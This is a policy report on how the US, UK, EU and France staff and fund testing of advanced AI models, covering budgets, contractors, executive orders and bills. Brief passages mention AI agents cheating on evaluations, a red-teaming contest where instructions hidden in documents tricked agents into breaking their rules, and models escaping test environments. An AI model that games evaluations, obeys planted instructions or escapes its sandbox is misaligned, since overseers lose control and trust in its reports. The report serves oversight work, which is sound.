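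CAISSI does not give a staff number on its website. If one employee costs about $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, so the center is unlikely to employ many more. FedScoop reported in July 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers both federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements. A guest whose university or company keeps paying their salary adds to the center's capacity without being on its payroll.

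Testing has also become more laborious. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told Burke that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and missed serious mistakes it made along the way. Agents can also cheat on evaluations, a problem CAISI has described in a research post. To catch these problems, testers have to review everything the agent did, which takes far more time than marking an answer right or wrong.

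NIST also pays outside bodies for AI work. In December 2025 it awarded $20 million to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the government, to set up two AI centers (King & Spalding, *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity*, 2026). The award equals two years of the testing center's budget. But the MITRE centers work on AI in manufacturing and on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so they should not count as capacity for testing dangerous models.

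### The national laboratories and the TRAINS taskforce

A small civilian center cannot have all the expertise it needs to test AI models. For example, judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous requires classified design information, and the people who know it work mainly at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. On 20 November 2024 the center therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it still chairs. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency (CISA); the National Institutes of Health; and the Energy Department, including ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

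Four of the ten laboratories also do technical work for the NRC: Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the others as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore and Savannah River. The members agreed to lend the taskforce expertise, equipment and other resources. They planned to develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military uses.

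NIST and the Energy Department have not published how many people, hours or dollars the laboratories have put into TRAINS. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named two employees to represent it, the psychologist Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI. Both had other work at the laboratory. They could presumably call on colleagues, but outsiders cannot tell whether PNNL contributes two people for a few days a month or a team of twenty. PNNL employs several thousand people, so counting everyone at the member laboratories would greatly exaggerate the help TRAINS gets.

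More is public about the laboratories' direct work with AI companies, which began before TRAINS existed. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the agency and the laboratories had helped it build a classifier that separates harmful conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. In preliminary tests the classifier sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how well GPT-4o could help people with practical work in a biology laboratory. These projects show that the laboratories can do this kind of testing, but the companies and agencies have not published what the work cost either.

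The Energy Department also runs testbeds for AI used in the power grid. Lawrence Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office opened the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026, as described in the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Electric utilities and their suppliers upload models that they use to plan or run the grid, and the platform attacks each model to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely, leak private data or fail. Utilities can use the results to compare products before buying one. Sandia's similar project, STAISYS, subjects AI systems to cyberattacks in a simulated power network.

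Both projects test whether an attacker could damage an AI system, while CAISI and TRAINS focus more on what an attacker could do with one. Sandia's C2E2 project uses AI to find intruders in energy networks, with 95 percent accuracy according to ExecutiveGov. An Energy Department program called AI-FORTS covers both of Sandia's projects, so counting all its staff as AI testers would include many people who have never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

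### Scale AI and the DualChem benchmark

The best-documented case of a private company working for the center is Scale AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers and governments. In February 2025, Scale signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the center. Such agreements let a federal agency and a company do research jointly. The first product, DualChem, came out in October 2026 and is a benchmark, or standardized test, for models.

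DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as how to design and make molecules, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are "dual-use" because the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Most earlier benchmarks asked openly harmful questions, which a model can easily recognize and refuse.

The government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale says that experts curated the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, without specifying who employed the experts or evaluators. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, worked with the center's staff. Scale then ran about 30 leading models on the test.

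The models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. They often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was. Sehwag had expected them to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer in the opposite case, but she found no such pattern. The models usually answered even the questions they had recognized as dual-use. These results are useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, and a set of questions can only test what the model knows.

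Scale keeps the data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests for this reason. But the secrecy also prevents outside chemists from looking for bad questions, so the center has to do this itself. The center would be an informed customer only if it had chemists who could reject a question or a scoring rule. With a staff of its size, that may mean one or two people, or help from a laboratory.

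Neither partner has announced who paid for DualChem. Under federal law an agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to this kind of agreement but cannot pay the company, so Scale most likely covered its own costs. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could easily build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about. The prospect of that business gave Scale a commercial reason to cover the costs. More tests would also give the government cheap capacity, at least until Scale began charging for them.

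The arrangement also carries an organizational conflict of interest. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta, which develops leading models, bought 49 percent of Scale. Scale also earns money from other developers. The conflict-of-interest law that binds the NRC does not cover the center. DualChem's fixed question subjects and the government's ability to rerun the test itself offer some protection against favoritism, but a center that relied on Scale for many tests would need a conflict-of-interest rule.

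### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which moved the most sensitive testing away from the center. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting officials such as the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

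Under the order, a company that has trained a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software can ask the government whether the model is covered. Officials test the model, and the NSA director decides. If it is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can repair their own systems. The government helps choose these partners. After the partners have had early access, the company can release the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory license.

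The order's scope was negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, to the departments to consult, but it does not mention the testing center.

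There is a good argument for putting the NSA in charge of testing. Its staff break into foreign networks, and they know attack methods that civilian testers have never seen. That knowledge is secret for much the same reason as nuclear weapons designs. Developers might also be more willing to give a dangerous model to an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), notes that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert could catch a mistake. She proposes that research centers sponsored by the Defense Department check the standards. French law, by contrast, keeps assessment and decision apart within ASNR. An American decision that a model is covered has lighter consequences, since it leads only to a request for access. Wrongly deciding that a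 model is not covered could be more serious, because the public would not learn of the decision.

The order provides no money and relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources. The service also warned that the review could miss models if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order covers only cyber abilities, so chemical and biological testing stays with the civilian center and its partners.

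Although testing is voluntary, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model will know about that case, and could reasonably conclude either that cooperating is safer or that it should tell officials as little as possible.

### The center loses its directors and its public voice

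The center also lost two directors while its tasks were changing. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought this had to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

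The same Wall Street Journal story, from June, reported that White House officials had told the center to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the White House finished the executive order. It also reported that after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while the order was being implemented, though internal testing continued. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order had a new group do what the center was already doing.

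The halt has outlasted its stated reason, the 60-day period for setting up the new testing process, which ended on 1 August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and Burke said in November that the center had ceased to publish its research. This is slightly too strong, because the center has published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the halt began. A likely explanation is that the administration objects less to public criticism of Chinese models, though nobody has said so officially.

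OpenAI, one of the center's defenders, called in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the center was capable of sophisticated testing. Because the center tests OpenAI's own models, the motive for this support is unclear. OpenAI may value the center's competence, or it may simply prefer a civilian office it has known for years to security agencies that could delay a release.

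The administration then brought the center closer to the White House. In April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to run it with him. According to a Reuters item on CNA, a White House official told the news site The Information in October that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In Burke's story, which also ran as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), two former officials said only that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

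Supporters of the change think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since an expert body is of little use if nobody consults it, as Japan's JNES found before Fukushima. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The halt in publication makes this fear harder to dismiss, because Americans can no longer compare most of the center's findings with what officials decide, as the French could with IRSN's opinions. The center's senior staff may also now answer to the people who make the decisions.

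Meanwhile, more bodies have taken an interest in AI testing. Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. It began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its relationship to the center is unclear. On 3 December, members of the force met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

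These auditors will also be outside experts, but they will work for the AI companies, which choose them and can replace any whose findings they dislike. In Germany, a nuclear operator pays for the expert, but the state chooses who it is. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in Burke's story what role remains for government testers if the largest companies hire their own auditors. The administration has not yet said how it will check the auditors' work, and the center that could do so has no permanent director.

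## AI evaluation in Britain, the European Union and France

To test advanced AI models, Britain hires experts, the European Union employs a small team and buys more expertise through contracts, and France coordinates experts who already work for four public bodies. Of the three, only the European Union can force a company to open a model to its testers or keep a model off the market. The British and French testers advise, as the American center does.

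### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT states that AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and has access agreements with the major developers. But AISI has no regulatory powers, and no British body licenses AI models. If its testers found a dangerous ability, ministers would have to persuade the developer to act.

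Many of the AI Security Institute's senior people come from the companies it tests or from the security services. According to the institute, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Staff who came from developers know how those companies work, but they also test their former employers' models. Nuclear specialists who once worked for an applicant are in a similar position.

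Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says that AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025. These figures are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years. Either way, AISI's budget is several times the $10 million a year its American counterpart gets. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That equals nearly two years of the present budget, but AFP does not give the period it covers.

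It is harder to establish how much of the money goes to outsiders. The figure of 100 leaves out AISI's policy, operations and strategy staff. If AISI has 200 people in all and each costs £150,000 a year, staff would take £30 million, less than half of the budget. The rest could go to computing, contracts and grants. Both assumptions are rough, but they suggest that outside spending could be large.

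The known contracts are small. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records £720,000 for a specialist organization to recruit the experts behind the International AI Safety Report, a research review supported by about 30 countries and international bodies. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice on the government's procurement site, shows about £64,000 for an outside review of methods at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In February 2026 AISI also announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The grants pay for research that may be useful in time, but the grantees do not test models for AISI.

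A spring 2025 test of AI agents shows how AISI and outsiders can divide the work. Gray Swan, an American security company, ran a public competition to trick 22 agents into breaking their rules, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent would read. AISI helped sponsor the competition, and its researchers wrote up the results with Gray Swan's. The participants, who were not employees of either organization, made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. AISI's own staff could hardly have produced so many attacks.

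AISI also wrote Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, which testers in other countries use. A comparison that counts only what a body buys would leave out what it supplies to others.

The main complaint in AISI's early years was about access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release. The access agreements are the government's answer, but they are voluntary, so a developer that disliked AISI's findings could let its agreement lapse.

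The cost of testing is a newer problem. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's July 2026 warning that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that gets more computing time can make more attempts and follow longer plans, so two institutes with equal staff may reach different conclusions about the same model because one can afford longer runs.

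The government also accepts help from the companies whose models AISI tests. A new biosecurity program, separate from AISI, will get £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a budget summary by the trade association techUK. The credits may be useful, since the program's laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. But relying on two developers for what could be more than half of the program's resources gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with them.

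### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Commission does this work through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

If the AI Office suspects that a model helps people make nerve agents, it first asks the provider for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the whole Union, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation, including to its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover,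 whichever is higher.

Three articles bring in outside experts.

| Article | What it provides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf | In force; no appointment widely reported |
| 68 | A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities | 60 members, appointed in June 2026 |
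| 84 | The Commission designates testing support structures, which test AI for the authorities, develop methods and give technical advice | Apparently none designated |

The Commission can appoint experts under Article 92 from the scientific panel or elsewhere, but they must be independent of every AI provider. Article 92 thus resembles the German Atomic Energy Act, under which an authority chooses an expert for a particular question but makes the decision itself. The testing support structures of Article 84 would be the AI Act's closest equivalent to a permanent technical support organization. Until the Commission designates one, it has to rely on its own staff, the panel and contractors.

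Members of the AI Act's scientific panel serve for two years and can be reappointed, and the panel may include at most three citizens of any one country, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. The panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, and an alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, says that the companies had to list every such case, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

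The panel's sixty members are well-known specialists who can ask good questions, but they all have other jobs. The panel helps the AI Office more in deciding what to examine than in carrying out the examination.

### How many people work on it

Before the new powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

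Press counts from the summer differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Politico counted 37 officials, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, tportal's Croatian summary of its story. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described "an additional 38 people" who would start monitoring AI companies. If these 38 were additional, the EU would have about 75 people on the task. More likely, AP counted the same unit, and the figures differ because of vacancies, part-time staff and the date of each count.

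The unit had trouble hiring, and from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 it had no permanent head. The head of the whole AI Office ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. The criticism has continued since the powers began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints about the pace and resources of enforcement, including from an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

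Delescluse has said that the Commission has ways to make companies use the best available methods when they assess their own models. This is sensible for a unit of 40, because the developers do most of the testing and the officials check it. To check it properly, the officials would still need their own test tools and specialist knowledge, and the AI Office went to contractors for both.

### The tender for safety evaluations

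In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing agents. Four of the lot values come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, and the rest are calculated by subtraction.

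| Lot | Value (€ million) | Known winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.8 | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2. Cyberattacks | 2.0 | not widely reported |
| 3. Loss of control over AI | 1.8 | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.2 | not widely reported |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 2.3 for lots 5 and 6 together | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark |
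| 6. Software for testing agents | | not widely reported |

Sociotechnical risks arise from the way people and institutions use a model, for example when it discriminates against some applicants. The names for lot 1 come from *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, and those for lot 5 from Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) names the three organizations that work on loss of control without giving a lot number, but the subject matches lot 3.

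The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets much the same tasks for each type of risk. For lot 1, the contractors would hold workshops with the AI Office to work out, step by step, how a model could contribute to a chemical attack, and to agree on thresholds at which the danger becomes serious. They would adapt public tests and write new ones that stay private to the Commission. They would also draw up a standard procedure and a report template. The AI Office could order more complex evaluations from them, such as red-teaming exercises or uplift studies. The contractors would also regularly brief officials on new models and incidents.

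SecureBio, which studies biological threats, says that over three years it will fit existing tests, such as its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's system and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also have human experts take the tests, so that officials can compare the experts' scores with a model's (SecureBio (2026)).

Procurement took about half a year. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the call was open in July 2025, with bids due on 25 August. Technopolis started work in January 2026. That is quite fast for a public contract, but slow compared with how often developers release new models. The contract runs to the end of 2028, when the questions in the original bid will be old. The AI Office can make some adjustments through the briefings and on-demand evaluations.

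The tender adds about €3 million a year for three years, so the contractors have far less money than AISI. But they know enough virology to write the questions, which few officials in Brussels do.

### Contractors with several clients

The same few organizations appear repeatedly. EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI systems, appears in two of the lots. SecureBio already had a contract with the American testing center. The Irish Times points out that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The AI Office supervises all three. METR usually responds to concerns about its independence by saying that AI companies don't pay for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious financial motive, but METR still needs the developers' goodwill to keep studying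 their unreleased models.

The contractors and the scientific panel overlap too. The panel's members include Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The Commission appoints members in a personal capacity. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, and none of the three organizations is a provider. But the panel advises on evaluation methods, so these members may have to judge tools that their employers supplied to the AI Office. They should recuse themselves from those discussions, as the IAEA would expect of a nuclear expert who had worked on the same case.

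The AI Act's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to involve external evaluators. The AI Office wants to score these evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026 and reported on the discussion in October, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It would make sense to apply the same scoring to the Commission's own contractors.

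In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators, outsiders with long-term, nearly employee-level access to a company's internal models, staff and documents. Their role would be roughly that of a TÜV inspector at a German nuclear plant. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions including who should grade such evaluators, what they may publish, and whether they should rotate or observe a waiting period between jobs. The German states have had the same experts at the same plants for decades and could contribute some experience on the last question.

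### France's federation

The French government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. Unlike IRSN, which was a public institute with its own staff and budget, INESIA has no legal existence of its own. The founding announcement, reprinted in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, gives it the task of bringing together four existing bodies without creating a new legal structure:

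- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government service that provides technical expertise on digital platforms

The prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security steers it along with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The secretariat is also ANSSI's parent body, and the directorate manages PEReN's staff and money.

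In *INESIA* (2025), the trade publication LeMagIT noted that France was late, that the institute would mostly give advisory opinions, and that its role was less crucial than the government's publicity implied. But LeMagIT also thought the federation logical, given how the French administration works. A federation is quick to set up and uses people who already know the subject. Its weakness is that it has no staff of its own, so if ministers wanted a new model tested within a week, they would have to persuade the heads of several bodies to drop other work.

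INESIA published its program a year later. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026), it has eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Four of them support regulation, and one of these will supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the AI Act. Another is an open-source library for checking software that detects AI-generated text, images, sound and video. In SEPIA, which began in 2025, ANSSI leads work on the security of AI products. It lists known attacks and develops penetration tests, which outside auditors will carry out, probably with ANSSI's certification.

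In another group of projects, on the most capable models, INESIA's members want to test claims that now come mainly from the developers. LeMagIT writes that outsiders generally have to take the developers' word on the gravest dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The members plan to compare methods for reducing these risks and build test data, for agents as well as models. So far they have mostly published plans rather than results about particular models, although France took part in joint tests that the international network of AI institutes ran in 2025.

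Access to models is the main obstacle. Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, argued in November 2026 that evaluation will remain a utopia if developers refuse to share information such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He wants France to have its own test benches so that developers have a reason to talk to its researchers (Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*). His reasoning is plausible for an institute without legal powers, but the AI Office can already demand access, and INESIA could probably see more models by working for the Office than by trying to interest developers.

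In July 2026, France and Germany agreed that their evaluation bodies would work together and strengthen the expertise available to the AI Office. Their declaration specified no projects or funding, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). The article still referred to INESIA as a future institute, although INESIA had launched a year and a half earlier.

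### Published and missing figures

| Figure | UK AISI | EU AI Office | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for this work | over 100 technical staff | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit | none published |
| Annual budget | about £66 million | no separate figure for the unit | none published |
| Outside work | single contracts and grants, no ready total | €9.08 million tender | none published |

The staff figures measure different things. The British figure covers only technical staff, while the European one covers everyone in the unit, and it is unclear how many of them test models rather than read documents or write legal letters. In France, the staff numbers of INESIA's four member bodies are public, but almost all of those people do other work. INESIA's founding announcement mentions no new posts or money for these bodies.

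None of the three appears to publish how many hours outsiders work for it, a figure GRS reports every year. In the European case, the price is only a rough guide to those hours, because the €1.8 million for lot 1 has to pay for specialists, subcontractors, workshops and human test-takers, and only the contractors and the Commission know how it is divided.

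## Proposals to give AI evaluation to laboratories, research centers and contractors

The American testing center is tiny, so most plans to enlarge the government's capacity draw on experts who already work elsewhere. Four bills in Congress, one of which has lapsed, would use the Energy Department and its national laboratories. Mingyan Liu's plan, written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), would use research centers that the Defense Department sponsors. AI companies and the state of California rely more on private evaluators.

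| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays | What developers hand over | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Energy Department, plus outside assessors where feasible | Nobody rules on the results; a developer must take part before it can release a model | No funding in the bill | On request: code, training data, weights, details of training | No reported vote |
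| H.R. 9965, the ATOMIC Act (2026) | National laboratories | Nobody; Congress gets reports | No amount announced | Secure access and technical information | No reported vote |
| TEST AI Act | NIST and the Energy Department | Nobody; the results improve measurement standards | No amount announced | Apparently nothing compulsory | Not law |
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | Energy Department | Nobody | Congress, as part of $2.4 billion a year | Nothing compulsory | Lapsed |
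| FAS plan (2026) | Defense Department research centers | Federal agencies with security clearances | Probably the Defense Department | Early access, voluntarily | No agency has announced that it will adopt it |

The four bills would produce information that Congress, developers and standards bodies could use later, but none would let an official reject a model because it did badly in a test.

The pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But in early December there was still no consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump also suggested in September that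 he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in September 2025. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing program for any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The secretary could propose another definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution. The threshold could therefore go out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

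Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including a model's weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The largest companies could afford that minimum, about $365 million a year, so the ban on release is the stronger threat.

The department would run classified tests in which attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies try to get around the model's safeguards. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

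If the tests showed that a model would explain how to make a nerve agent, the department would report this to the developer and recommend safeguards. But a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model the next day, because the ban applies only to developers that do not take part. The bill contains no safety criteria for release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet such criteria. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress recommendations for a permanent system, which could include licensing. If superintelligent AI seemed likely, the program would also have to propose options for dealing with it, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

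Gathering evidence before writing rules is reasonable, but the list of things to test for is too long. It includes harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, on which the Energy Department has no special knowledge. The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is so broad that it would cover ordinary software faults, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The text also never mentions the national laboratories, although the department would almost certainly use them because it has few other people who could do the work.

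S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. This was probably S. 2938, although they have also sponsored a bill on AI and personal data. By the end of that month Hawley was concentrating on a different approach and had announced legislation to make companies liable for damage by AI agents they had designed recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

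### A program for nuclear risks alone

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill with a much narrower subject on 27 July 2026, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 9965, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, would create an evaluation program at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

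Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether AI models reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably in high-stakes situations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The program would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) describes heavy use of computing as an alternative condition, which could bring in a few more companies. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for seven years.

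Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the testing is "not putting guardrails on it" and that any rules would be discussed later. The ATOMIC Act would therefore let developers decide what to do about a dangerous model, as S. 2938 would.

The narrow subject is an advantage because it draws on what the laboratories know best. It also fits a limit that Congress put on the NNSA's budget in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision. Under the US Code wording, reprinted by CustomsMobile, the NNSA may spend its AI research money only on its nuclear security missions. It could pay for a test of whether a model helps to design a bomb, but probably not for a test of whether an agent lies to an office worker.

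The program would miss smaller developers. Caprio argued that testing the largest ones would in effect test the others too, because many smaller models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from the answers of larger ones. This argument is weak because a model that learned from another's answers may have acquired the knowledge without the safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove whatever safeguards it has.

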